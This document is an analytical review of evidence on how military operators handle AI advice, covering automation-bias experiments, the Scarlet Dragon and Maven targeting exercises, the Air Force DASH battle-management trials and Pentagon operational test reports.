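Fatigue did not clearly increase wrong acceptance or wrong rejection. The statistical evidence was almost evenly balanced between a change and no change in wrong acceptance, and it favoured no change in wrong rejection. The invented operator who accepts every box by the second night is therefore plausible, but not supported by this experiment.

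The experiment doesn't refute the story either. The tired sessions always came last, so practice may have made up for some of the fatigue. Each session contained only five targets of the main type, so an individual operator's score is very coarse. Nobody worked without the software while tired, so the experiment cannot show that the software protected tired operators. Rested operators found 79 per cent of the targets both with and without it.

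Fatigue did affect how well the operators judged their own detections. On a five-point scale, their average confidence in false detections rose from 2.1 when rested to 2.5 on the second morning, while their confidence in correct ones stayed about the same. In real missions, commanders use these ratings to decide what to send to investigate a suspected threat. A tired operator may find as many targets as before but give the commander a less accurate idea of which ones are real. The operators' trust in the software also fell when they were tired.

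### Time pressure, workload and false alarms

There is little direct evidence about time pressure. In the nine-country experiment, participants changed their answers after AI advice 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds (standard error 0.4). But Horowitz and Kahn varied difficulty by changing both the time limit (ten or seven seconds) and how much of the aircraft was hidden. Taking advice may be sensible when a feature is completely hidden, however much time there is, so the result can't be attributed to the three-second difference in time limits.

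The evidence on workload points more clearly towards operators accepting wrong advice. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed work on automation in aviation, medicine and the military. They attributed over-reliance to limited attention, which leads people to check a machine less when they are busy. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), which summarises the review, adds that people skip independent checks especially often under heavy mental load.

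Operators can also rely too little on an aid. Smith and colleagues cite an experiment with a simulated drone in which operators complied less with alerts when many of them were false. In another experiment they cite, people relied less on an aid after it made mistakes on easy targets, even though it was perfect on hard ones. A crew that sees the labelling tool mislabel a tractor as a tank might likewise ignore it when it correctly labels a real tank under a net.

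But a system's obvious mistakes can also keep people alert. In a luggage-screening experiment, participants detected threats more accurately when the objects the system wrongly flagged looked clearly different from real threats. False alarms therefore have mixed effects, which probably depend partly on whether the operator can easily recognise them.

### Explanations and displayed confidence

Researchers often test explanations with a task in which software recommends one of two uncrewed vehicles for a mission and the participant accepts or rejects its choice. They call a system more transparent if it shows more of how it reached its advice. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, describes experiments in which greater transparency increased both correct acceptances and correct rejections. An army would want this result, because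 an explanation that only increased trust would also lead people to accept more bad advice.

The benefit of transparency is moderate. *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, an experiment with 73 undergraduates, cites an improvement of 0.43 standard deviations in earlier studies by the same team. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues found that extra information improved decisions only when it came with a recommendation. They had expected it to be most useful to people who received no recommendation. A recommendation may help by giving people something definite to check.

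Reading explanations also takes attention. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, participants had to identify which ship was behaving like an attacker. They processed the explanations but were no more accurate than people who had the automation alone. The researchers suggest that keeping track of the ships' movements may have left too little mental capacity to use the explanations. A gunner with two other radios to answer might have the same difficulty.

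*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that information about the system's reasoning improved how accurately people used its advice, but confidence information did not. Confidence scores are quicker to read than a paragraph of explanation, and one experiment is not enough to dismiss them, because they could be more useful for some tasks or if better designed. But if a system displays a percentage beside each label, testers can't assume that operators will use it to find the errors.

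### Training, experience and warnings

Of these experiments, the West Point comparison comes closest to testing military training, but people were not randomly assigned to attend West Point. Experiments in medicine provide better evidence on experience because their participants are professionals with years of relevant practice.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. To establish trust, the experimenters made the first ten suggestions correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent among the least experienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 per cent among the most experienced.

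*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people interpreting X-ray images, found a smaller effect. Wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students. Correct feedback raised accuracy by about 13 points, both overall and among students. The average effect of such a tool therefore depends on how often it is right.

Armies could also warn operators that the AI makes mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* tested this by having participants classify samples of dark and light cells. When the AI gave wrong advice, participants who had been warned made errors on 32 per cent of samples, compared with 35 per cent for those who hadn't. People working without AI were wrong only 4 per cent of the time. The warning helped more in a second phase, which tested whether people had absorbed the AI's bias. Error rates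 on the same kind of sample were then 15 per cent with the warning and 24 per cent without it.

Warnings have given mixed results in the military tasks too. The Australian cadets were warned and ignored even the correct labels, whereas most people still followed the robot after it said it was fallible. An operator can't tell from a general warning which piece of advice is wrong. Practice on examples of a tool's typical errors might work better, but none of these experiments randomly assigned military operators to such training.

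### Intelligence analysis and language models

A language model can give an intelligence analyst a wrong answer and a fluent argument for it. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) tested what helps people find such errors. Participants checked AI-generated answers using the full source document, a search tool that retrieved relevant passages from it, or a language model's explanation of whether the source supported the answer. They worked faster with the passages than with the full document, with comparable accuracy. The explanations were also fast to use, but participants relied on them too much and were less accurate. Long answers could make this worse.

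The passages are useful because they provide evidence from outside the model. A language model's explanation may be wrong in the same way as the answer it is meant to check. Explanations may also have done better in the vehicle experiments because they showed information that participants could compare for themselves.

Professional training does not remove automation bias. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomised trial in which physicians showed significant automation bias when a language model gave them wrong advice. No equivalent trial with serving military personnel appears to have been published, either for intelligence analysis or for command decisions such as where to send a unit.

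There is little public work on intelligence analysis. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) calls human oversight the "most proposed and least evaluated" part of responsible AI in that field. In the only directly relevant result it found, ten expert reviewers judged deceptive reports on cyber threats to be genuine just as often as they did authentic ones. Ten people are too few to give a reliable rate, but the result is discouraging. The review also describes a careful system of human checkpoints whose designers never tested whether analysts caught errors at them.

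### When human review catches errors

In every trial of the drone-strike experiments, a human made the final decision. An inspector who checked only the procedure would have found full human control, because it included a first judgement, a second opinion and a separate decision to fire. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that having people deliberate before they see AI advice might reduce overtrust. That may help, but their participants had already committed to an answer before the robot gave its opinion, and most reversed it when the robot disagreed.

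Human reviewers can also make an accurate system's decisions less accurate. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* describes five experiments in which people decided whether two photographs showed the same face. With help from an algorithm that was more than 90.5 per cent accurate, people did better than they did alone, but never as well as the algorithm alone. They overturned some of its correct decisions and failed to fix its errors.

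Human review helped in some experiments. The sonar operators rejected about three-quarters of the wrong cues, even after a night without sleep, though they also rejected about a fifth of the correct ones. The West Point cadets rarely switched to wrong advice when they could see the aircraft's features. Participants checking a language model's answers did well when they had passages from the source. In all three experiments, people could check the AI's advice against other information. In the drone-strike task, where most people deferred to the AI, they had only a fading memory to check it against.

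This pattern is only suggestive, because the experiments differ in many other ways. The radiologists were badly misled even though they could see the mammograms, so seeing the evidence isn't enough to keep people from being misled when it is hard to interpret.

### How far the results apply to combat

Most of these participants were students, cadets or members of the public, and their tasks were short. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes. Participants were not in danger, and their mistakes could not kill anyone. Fear might make soldiers check more carefully or accept the first answer offered. These experiments can't show which, although accident inquiries have found that air-defence crews trusted faulty automation in real operations.

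The AI in experiments is also wrong unusually often. Its advice was wrong in half of the aircraft rounds with a suggestion, and in 30 per cent of the mammograms after the first ten. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), an experiment with trauma clinicians, used simulated advice that was 75 per cent accurate. Since people check more carefully when errors are frequent, experiments may underestimate how often operators in service accept wrong advice. They may overestimate it for crews who can ask a colleague or look through another sensor, because few participants could do either.

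Trained operators, like other people, accept some wrong advice and reject some correct advice. Serving personnel did so in the sonar experiment, and doctors did so in the mammogram experiment. There is good evidence that experience makes radiologists less likely to accept wrong advice, but only indirect evidence that it does the same for soldiers. Detailed information removed the Israeli participants' reluctance to approve AI-recommended strikes, but the evidence that explanations help people tell good advice from bad comes largely from civilian participants. The fatigue results come from 36 people and one task.

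## Exercises and field trials with military users

Most participants in the controlled experiments spent a few minutes on a simplified task. In an exercise, serving soldiers work through a whole mission, often for days and with their own equipment. Several of the best-known figures about military AI come from exercises and similar events. These figures are harder to interpret than experimental results because the organisers usually had aims besides measurement.

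### How an exercise differs from an operational test

Testers run an operational test to find out whether a system works, whereas commanders run an exercise to train a unit or demonstrate what it can do. If a tool breaks down during an exercise, the commander can reasonably put it aside and carry on, because the soldiers still need the training. The breakdown would count as a result in a test, but in an exercise it may go unrecorded unless someone is assigned to write it down.

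The developer's staff are also often present at exercises, which aren't covered by the legal limits on contractors' involvement in a major weapon's initial operational test. Suppose the hypothetical labelling tool freezes six times in one night, and each time a company engineer restarts it within a minute. The crew will remember that the tool worked, though without the engineer they might have gone back to binoculars after the first freeze.

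*AI on the Frontline* (Kreps, 2025) describes exercises as a bridge between laboratory trials and deployment, where developers learn quickly from operators. At Talisman Sabre 2025, for example, allied forces used software that combined sensor data during live-fire, amphibious, air and naval operations. That mixture of equipment is hard to reproduce in a laboratory. But Kreps warns that results may overstate readiness if an exercise lacks the stress and unpredictability of a real adversary.

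### Scarlet Dragon

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* distinguishes two easily confused uses of the name "Maven". Project Maven is a Pentagon programme, founded in 2017, whose products include models that recognise objects in images. The Maven Smart System is a software platform, built mainly by Palantir, that shows those models' detections on a map alongside data from many other sources. A user can select a target on the platform, compare the available weapons and order a strike.

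The Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys at short notice to crises abroad, developed its version of the platform through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. The first, in 2020, was a tabletop exercise in the basement of the corps's headquarters, and the corps now holds three a year. Probasco studied the series for *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) through interviews and a visit to one exercise in June 2023. Soldiers practise finding possible targets, identifying them, ruling out unlawful ones, setting priorities and assigning weapons. They start with simple simulations and end by firing live rounds at practice targets.

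In an early exercise, an algorithm used commercial satellite images to find an inflatable tank in the open, and a Marine missile system hit it. Passing the target from the algorithm to the missile system took 743 minutes, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*, and the corps later cut this to less than a minute. In a later, more demanding exercise, participants scanned 7,200 square kilometres between Virginia and Georgia before an aircraft dropped two bombs on range targets, as Army Times' *Army’s ‘Scarlet Dragon’ uses AI with Navy, Air Force and Marine assets* reported.

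The reduction from 743 minutes to one is an achievement, but it measures how fast a target moves through the system, not whether the target is the right one. An inflatable tank is a sensible, cheap stand-in on a firing range, but in a war it would be a decoy, and an algorithm that labelled it as a tank would be wrong.

Probasco describes the exercises as operational tests within a 90-day cycle of development, testing, feedback and production. They resembled operational tests in that soldiers carried out a complete mission and a separate company, MORSE Corporation, ran continuous testing and evaluation. However, engineers from the suppliers sat beside the soldiers, teaching them to use the system and collecting their complaints. This was partly realistic, because Palantir engineers also went with the corps on several deployments, but it would be less realistic for an ordinary unit that received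 the software without the engineers.

The soldiers noticed that an algorithm was performing worse as the weather changed, and worked with the developers to improve it. Some had been sceptical from the start, and operators later switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy falling. Probasco calls this justified scepticism, and it is encouraging evidence that operators can supervise a tool. But the interviews could only reveal drops in accuracy that somebody had noticed. To learn how many the soldiers missed, testers would have had to plant errors or compare the soldiers' decisions with a reliable record of what was on the ground.

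### Twenty people instead of two thousand

In the corps's best-known result, about 20 people using the Maven Smart System matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to Probasco. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which then ran much of Project Maven, repeated the comparison in 2025.

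The comparison is between an exercise and a war. The 2003 cell dealt with real Iraqi forces that moved and hid, while the corps had practice targets and two more decades of progress in satellites, networks and computers. Even if the system accounts for most of the difference, the result concerns efficiency and doesn't show that the smaller team chose the right targets as often as the larger one.

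Army leaders hope that firing units will eventually make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If all 20 people in the cell worked separately and without a break, they would have 72 seconds for each decision. If one officer approved them all, that officer would have 3.6 seconds for each. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) quotes an officer from Katrina Manson's book on Maven who described agreeing with the algorithm in a quick rhythm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." As with the labelling tool, quick acceptance alone doesn't show how many detections were wrong.

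### An early test of analysts and AI together

At an online event in October 2021, Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, who led the corps's work on AI targeting, described a recent test in which the corps measured accuracy. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In DOD Experiments, Target Identification Gets Faster, More Accurate With AI* reports that the AI alone achieved 44 per cent accuracy, human analysts alone about 85 per cent, and analysts who looked where the AI directed them more than 95 per cent. The work took about one hour with the AI, instead of more than five.

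The Defense Innovation Unit later asked for this three-way comparison, in 2026. An AI that was right less than half the time still made the analysts faster and more accurate, so a poor score for the AI alone is not enough reason to reject a tool.

But it isn't clear what the percentages measure. O'Callaghan said that with AI an analyst checked what the computer presented instead of looking at 700 square kilometres of imagery. If the AI had found only 44 per cent of the real targets, analysts who checked nothing else could not have found 95 per cent of them. Either they also searched elsewhere, or the figures measure the share of detections that are correct, which is called "precision", a word the magazine uses.

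If the 96 per cent is precision in the technical sense, meaning the share of marked places that are real targets, the team could have missed most of the targets. Suppose an area contains 100 real targets, and the AI marks 100 places, 44 of them correctly. Analysts who keep those 44 and reject all but two of the false ones have a precision of 96 per cent, but they have missed 56 targets. The corps may have done far better, but the three percentages don't show how many targets it missed.

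### The 2024 accuracy figures

Critics of Maven usually cite figures from 2024. According to Kane and Chaudhry, Maven identified objects correctly 60 per cent of the time in the corps's evaluations, and human analysts 84 per cent. The Kyiv Independent, which credits Bloomberg for the figures, describes them more narrowly, as the rates at which Maven and soldiers correctly identified a tank using various types of imagery. It adds that Maven's rate fell to 30 per cent in snow.

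The difference between "objects" and "a tank" matters, as does the scoring method, which neither account explains. If the 60 per cent is recall, Maven missed four tanks in ten. If it is precision, four in ten of its detections were wrong, and the figure does not measure how many tanks it missed.

The comparison also depends on whether the analysts had more time than the model, or information about the area that it lacked, and on who decided what each object really was. If another analyst identified the objects from the same image, the human answers might have matched the official ones partly because people make similar mistakes.

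An overall score also depends on the mix of images. Suppose a model is right 65 per cent of the time in clear conditions and 30 per cent in snow. If one image in seven shows snow, its overall score will be 60 per cent, but a unit fighting in snow will get only 30 per cent. Soldiers probably do worse in snow too, so a fair comparison would set Maven's 30 per cent against soldiers' accuracy on snowy images, not their overall 84 per cent.

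Terrain can matter as much as weather. According to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, models that succeeded 70 per cent of the time in Afghanistan succeeded only 30 per cent of the time in the Philippines, where people walked in front of dense green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Training a single algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images. An army can't gather those in advance for every place it might fight, so it needs to test again on arrival.

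The 60 per cent figure is not a reliable guide to Maven's accuracy today, because image recognition has improved since 2024 and the programme has had time to collect more data and retrain its models. CSIS writes that by all accounts the Maven Smart System performs dramatically better than it did then, but gives no new accuracy figure. *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), from the think tank SCSP, goes further, calling computer vision mature and faulting institutions for using it too little. It singles out detecting changes across wide areas and tracking objects over time. A tool can do both well and still confuse a tank with a truck, so SCSP's judgement does not replace a new comparison with analysts.

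In August 2026, Kane and Chaudhry described the 2024 figures as the most recent public test data and concluded that nobody outside the programme could say whether the gap between Maven and the analysts had closed, widened or reversed. By that time, the US military had used Maven in its campaign against Iran.

Kane and Chaudhry would let a model into a targeting cell only once its accuracy has been demonstrated against analysts. That is a reasonable minimum, but the 2021 test suggests that it could lead an army to reject a useful tool. A better requirement would be that analysts do better with the model than without it, in the conditions where they will work. Kane and Chaudhry do ask for experiments on people and machines together, including how carefully operators check recommendations at a realistic pace.

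### The Air Force's DASH experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force held three DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) experiments on AI for battle management, the work of directing aircraft and weapons during a fight. Unlike Scarlet Dragon, they were set up largely to compare people with software. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiments, told Osborn (2026) that the organisers wanted to know whether AI was ready, whether companies had usable tools and how good the AI was.

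The first experiment ran for two weeks in Las Vegas in April 2025. It concerned an early step in a decision, working out which actions against a target or other object are possible, permitted and desirable. Four industry teams and one from the Air Force's battle laboratory at Nellis wrote software with American and Canadian air battle managers, according to ExecutiveGov (2025). The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* describes the experiment as an event for building prototypes.

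The second, in the summer, was about choosing the best available weapon for a target. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* is the Air Force's own account. Seven teams, six of them from industry, watched crews work without AI and then designed tools to help them. In the final demonstrations, the organisers compared crews with and without the tools on speed, number of options and quality.

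The software produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as the human teams. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Henley reports that the software was about as accurate as people, and that in one case one adjustment would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90. The Air Force would have to test the adjusted tool on new problems to confirm that estimate.

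Major General Robert Claude, whose team ran the series, was more cautious in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He said that an algorithm produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while the operators took 16 minutes to produce three, but that the algorithm's plans were not necessarily viable. He gave the example of an error in which a weapon with an infrared sensor was assigned to a target in cloudy weather.

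The eight seconds don't include the time a person needs to find such an error. Suppose an officer takes two minutes to check a plan, and seven plans in ten are usable. The officer will find a usable one after about three minutes on average, still much less than 16 minutes. Checking all ten to find the best would take 20 minutes, longer than the operators needed to write their three. With 6,000 solutions to 20 problems, checking the 300 for each problem would take ten hours. More options help only if something other than a busy officer can reliably discard the bad ones.

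### Why 97 per cent against 48 per cent is not a verdict on human planners

In the third experiment, in September 2025, seven teams worked with American, Canadian and British operators on complete plans for problems such as moving aircraft from a damaged base. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97 per cent of the best AI tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48 per cent of the plans made by people. The AI systems could produce a plan in less than a minute, while people typically took about 19 minutes.

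These figures compare plans made by software with plans made by people, so they don't measure how well people plan when using the software. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the AI's plans as "about 80% solutions" that gave operators a good starting point. It would be useful to know how good the plans were after the operators had finished with them, and whether the operators had corrected the bad plans or made some good ones worse.

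The human baseline was also low, for reasons given in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the participants' normal training, such as protecting a disabled navy ship, and gave them an hour. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Both the people and the software received about 20 pages of briefing documents, but the people forgot or misremembered parts of them under pressure. The experiment is therefore good evidence that software can help people facing unfamiliar problems in a hurry, but weaker evidence that it plans better than an experienced staff working in its own field.

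The company behind the best tool had prepared by standardising the data, adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the written guidance into a form its software could use. The planning time of under a minute apparently excludes this work. In a war, the guidance and the data would keep changing, and somebody would have to repeat the work each time.

Reporting only the best tool's score also somewhat overstates the technology's performance. If six tools all produce usable plans 80 per cent of the time, and judges look at 20 plans from each, there is about a one in three chance that at least one tool will score 95 per cent or more by luck. Such luck is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 97 and 48, but an army choosing a supplier should test the winner again.

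Breaking Defense reports that the Air Force evaluated the plans. Neither the publication nor Henley identifies the evaluators, defines "viable", or reports whether the evaluators knew which plans came from software. They might have found a tidy, complete plan from a computer more convincing than a captain's rough notes, even if both would work equally well. The Air Force could have dealt with this by putting every plan into the same format and removing any mention of its source.

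Ohlund said that the team saw no hallucinations in the AI's output and that the 2025 experiments confirmed all their hypotheses. Ohlund also told Breaking Defense that none of the tools was ready for planning staffs, and that generating plans was only one of 13 steps towards an order that units can carry out. The software had trouble with weather in the second experiment, and the third included weather only when organisers announced effects such as a closed airfield. The Air Force planned three more experiments for 2026, starting in May, according to AFCEA.

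### Autonomous boats and aircraft

Vehicle trials can expose faults outside the task the engineers have concentrated on. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) describes an accident during a test of an autonomous boat. The boat was being towed out to sea when it accidentally switched into autonomous mode, turned and capsized the crewed boat towing it. It then headed towards the captain, who was in the water with a rope. The testers stopped and wrote new safety procedures.

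A trial of the boat's navigation would start after the tow, so it could easily miss this fault. Trial planners have to treat launching, towing, refuelling and recovery as part of the mission. People are closest to the boat during those stages, so an unexpected movement is also most dangerous then.

Adding AI to a drone can fail for less dramatic reasons. Manson, who reports for Bloomberg, says that developers adapted Maven's algorithms from satellite images to drones and trained them on many pictures of Chinese ships. In the summer of 2025, they showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff that the algorithms could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. The effort then partly stalled because fitting the algorithms to several types of drone was difficult, deliveries were late, and some manufacturers preferred their own software. The demonstration did not show that a unit would have a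 working drone.

Users can also cut a trial short before the AI has a chance to help. The War Zone describes tests by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, of AI assistants in fighter cockpits. At least one pilot switched the assistant off before it could help, convinced that it would be dangerous. This was good supervision if the pilot was right, but otherwise the Air Force had a useful tool that its pilots wouldn't use. Testers can determine whether the pilot was right only if they know what the assistant would have done next, for example by replaying the flight in a simulator.

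A successful vehicle trial shows little about rare faults. Fifty independent tows without incident would show with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 6 per cent, and a navy that tows boats every day would want a much lower rate.

### Comparing the designs

The corps's tests and the later DASH experiments differ most in what they compared:

| Event | Published comparison | Did it measure people using the AI? | Failures made public |
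|---|---|---|---|
| 18th Airborne Corps test, 2021 | AI alone, analysts alone, and both together | Yes | Error rates |
| 18th Airborne Corps evaluations, 2024 | AI alone and analysts alone | Not in these figures | Error rates, including a worse one in snow |
| DASH 2, 2025 | Crews with and without AI | Yes | A weapon unsuited to the weather; 70 per cent validity in one case |
| DASH 3, 2025 | AI plans and human plans | Not in the headline figures | Error rates for people and for the best tool |

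All four had a human baseline, which many sales demonstrations lack. But Air & Space Forces Magazine, Kane and Chaudhry, Henley, and Breaking Defense describe no blind scoring, no opponent who was free to react, and no failed communications link in any of them. The third DASH experiment did put its participants under time pressure. Adding an opponent would have been harder, because somebody would have had to learn the software's weaknesses and exploit them.

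Exercises could provide better evidence without becoming full operational tests. Kreps suggests giving several units the same inputs and comparing how they respond, which would show whether a result depends on one unusually good team. For one night of Scarlet Dragon, the corps could also run the system without the company's engineers, jam a data link and let the opposing soldiers move their decoys. A clerk with no stake in the system could log each failure and how long the soldiers took to notice it.

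## What official test reports and audits show

The Pentagon's test office (DOT&E) must report every year to the defence secretary and Congress on the operational testing it oversees, whereas a unit can finish an exercise without recording what failed. The office's most recent report, the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), covers October 2024 to September 2025. It includes results for ships, rifles, missiles and hospital billing software, and few of these systems depend on AI. The results are useful mainly as a base rate for how often military systems of any kind do well in operational testing.

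### The results for fiscal 2025

The test office published 28 evaluations during the year. In 26 of them it judged whether the testing was adequate, meaning that it produced enough realistic evidence for a verdict on the system, whether good or bad. It found the testing adequate in 16, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. These proportions are similar to those of the previous nine years.

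The verdicts on the systems were as follows. Survivability means the ability to withstand attack, including attacks on software.

| Verdict | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2016 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Operationally effective | 4 of 11 (36%) | 89 of 167 (53%) |
| Operationally suitable | 3 of 13 (23%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| Survivable | 6 of 12 (50%) | 40 of 132 (30%) |

The office judged four systems partially effective and three not effective. It judged two systems partially suitable and eight unsuitable.

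The totals are well below 28 because in many evaluations the office gave no verdict on one or more of these qualities. In ten reports, it had too little data from early testing or early fielding for a full assessment, so it could only comment on progress. In eight, it had not planned to assess every quality, either because an earlier report had done so or because the question was out of scope.

The 2025 results cover too few systems to show that American weapons got worse. If each of the 11 systems still had a 53 per cent chance of a favourable verdict on effectiveness, four or fewer would get one about one year in five by chance alone. The drop in suitability is harder to dismiss, because chance would produce a result at least that bad about one year in 17. Survivability, however, rose from 30 to 50 per cent, and chance would produce a result at least that good about one year in eight.

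The office also reports on whichever systems reach a test that year rather than a random sample, so results will look worse in a year full of early prototypes than in a year of upgrades to proven aircraft. Seven of the 28 evaluations were early fielding reports, which the office writes when a service issues a system before testing is complete. Only five covered initial operational tests.

The nine-year figures are much better evidence. Even in ordinary years, the office found only about half of the systems fully effective, and slightly fewer than half fully suitable. Most of these programmes would already have had developmental testing and many approvals. The same proportions may not hold for all military AI tools, because the office concentrates on large and difficult programmes, and some tools, such as one that drafts supply requests, are small and simple. But an official who has seen only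 a tool's certificates has little reason to be confident that it will pass its operational test.

All of these figures are American. They don't show how systems used by Britain, other NATO members or Israel perform, because those countries' forces buy different equipment and test it under their own rules.

### Why systems and tests fell short

Some of the systems that DOT&E did not find effective in fiscal 2025 could not complete one of their main missions. Others broke down too often, or did badly in some realistic conditions. The unsuitable systems had problems with reliability, safety and training. Other common faults were immature software, poor network connections and poor design for human users.

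In its initial operational test, the Navy's infrared search pod for the F/A-18 fighter detected realistic targets at useful ranges, but it needed restarting so often that it averaged four hours between failures. Two software updates raised the average to 12 hours, still short of the required 40. Testers found many of the faults only in integrated and operational testing, after what the test office calls a minimal developmental test programme with representative hardware.

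The Navy had the office's report when it approved full production of the pod in June 2025. A month later the office took the pod off its oversight list because development had stabilised and the Navy planned no significant upgrades. The Navy may well bring the pod up to 40 hours, but the office is now less likely to report whether it has.

In the same test, the Navy had too few pods to set some aside for the operational testers. Contractors maintained the ones it had, so the office couldn't assess whether sailors could maintain them. Company engineers at an AI exercise can likewise hide problems that troops would have maintaining the system themselves.

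Tests across the year fell short for other reasons too. Sometimes a service had fielded the system before any operational test, or had tested a different version from the one it fielded. Other tests had too little data, an inadequate simulation, or a range that couldn't reproduce realistic conditions. The office often attached conditions when it approved test plans. A common reason was that the plans covered too little of the operating environment, including arctic and tropical settings. Maven's image-recognition models have also done badly in snow and jungle.

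Real use does not always produce the evidence that defenders of early fielding expect, as the Navy's mine-hunting equipment for its littoral combat ships shows. In 2016 the Navy fielded two helicopter-borne systems, one to detect mines and one to destroy them, without an initial operational test. It has since given the test office data from real use, but the office found the data insufficient to determine whether ships with the equipment are effective. The Navy's programme office has said it does not plan to run the missing performance evaluation. In June 2025 the Navy secretary nevertheless certified that these ships, together with other mine-hunting forces, could replace the older minehunters in the Middle East.

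Nine years of use had therefore not answered a question that a planned test might have. Sailors use equipment to clear mines and have no particular reason to record how many it misses.

Testing can also fall behind when software is updated often. The Navy now releases new software for the F/A-18E/F and EA-18G aircraft every year. Testers started collecting data on the 2025 release in July, before the test office had received the overall test strategy, which it approved in September. A shortage of money had also stopped the test squadron from finishing its work on the EA-18G's previous software. The office asked the Navy to complete operational testing of the 2025 release before fielding later ones. This would be harder to do for AI models that change more often.

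Small updates raise the same issue. The Army wrote new software for the Javelin missile's lightweight launch unit to correct a fault, and expected to start fielding the launcher in early 2026. When the report went to press, the Army had not yet put the updates through integrated testing with soldiers. The office recommended that it do so before equipping the first Army unit.

The report also shows that official testers usually learn about operators through surveys. The test office considers it more critical than ever to measure workload, fatigue and frustration, given the planned extensive use of AI, but says that surveys are "often the only means" of doing so. When the Army tested its new personnel system, for example, human resources staff rated its usability as "marginal", and users said they had trouble finding some functions.

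Surveys work well for that sort of complaint. They are less useful for checking whether a crew supervises an AI system properly, because an operator who accepts every box might truthfully report a light workload and a pleasant screen.

### What operators did in tests of AI-enabled programmes

The fiscal 2025 report covers four programmes often associated with AI. Collaborative Combat Aircraft are uncrewed jets that the Air Force wants to fly alongside its fighters. TITAN is an Army ground station that uses AI to help find targets in data from many sensors. Orca is the Navy's extra-large uncrewed submarine, and IVAS was a headset that would have overlaid information on a soldier's view. The test office also ran a trial in which military staff used language models to summarise documents.

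| Programme | What DOT&E recorded for fiscal 2025 | What operators did |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborative Combat Aircraft | On the oversight list, but no chapter | No operator test described |
| TITAN | On the list; test strategy approved, but no chapter | No operator test described |
| Orca | On the list, but no chapter | No operator test described |
| IVAS | Army cancelled the test planned for April 2025 | Nothing, as the test did not happen |
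| Language models for staff summaries | One observation event and one field test | Staff used draft procedures; no results given |

None of these entries shows how well operators performed with AI. For TITAN, the office and the Army have agreed on a strategy for evaluating the system, but the evaluation comes later. The office approved 87 individual test plans during the year. It lists three only as classified, and none of the others is for Collaborative Combat Aircraft, TITAN or Orca.

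IVAS is a doubtful example of military AI, because the office describes a display, thermal and low-light sensors, a radio and mapping software but doesn't mention AI. Microsoft asked to transfer the contract to Anduril, a defence technology company, and in April 2025 the Army agreed, cancelled the test and stopped work on fielding the headset. A successor, Soldier Borne Mission Command, was due to enter the fast "middle tier" of acquisition in December 2025. IVAS was still on the oversight list in September 2025, five months after the cancellation, so a system's presence on the list doesn't mean that anyone is testing it.

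The trial of language models went beyond the office's AI manual, which excludes generative AI. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) and US Northern Command thought that language models could save their staffs time on tasks such as reviewing documents. The trial's organisers wrote procedures for using the models, meant to save time without losing accuracy or adding risk. They watched staff use a draft of the procedures and then ran a field test. The final version was due to go to the two commands in early 2026.

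This test evaluated instructions for using AI, not a particular model. That is sensible because a procedure may stay useful after the supplier replaces the model. DOT&E does not report how many summaries contained errors, how many of those the staff caught, or whether staff without the procedures caught fewer, so readers cannot judge whether the procedures worked. The test does show that the office can have ordinary users try generative AI without waiting for a new manual.

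Some preparations for later tests look promising. The office approved a test strategy for an autonomous Army transport vehicle, and a centre the office runs offered to shine lasers at the vehicle's distance sensors, as an enemy might. Another project, on uncrewed and autonomous systems in naval operations, held its first field test in mid-2025. The test was meant to refine ideas about how fleets could use these systems, so it was closer to an exercise than a pass-or-fail test.

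### The shrinking oversight list

The test office follows only the programmes on its oversight list. According to GAO, the number of programmes on the list was between 237 and 266 from fiscal 2021 to 2024. It then fell from 265 to 173 in a single year, a cut of just over a third. (POGO gives slightly different totals, with a fall from 251 to 152.)

Not all of these removals reduced real oversight. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that some programmes had finished testing, some had ended and others had merged. The Army's personnel system left the list because the tests needed for formal purchasing decisions were complete. In other cases the office decided that its oversight was no longer necessary. Outsiders would most want to examine these removals, but the totals don't show how many there were.

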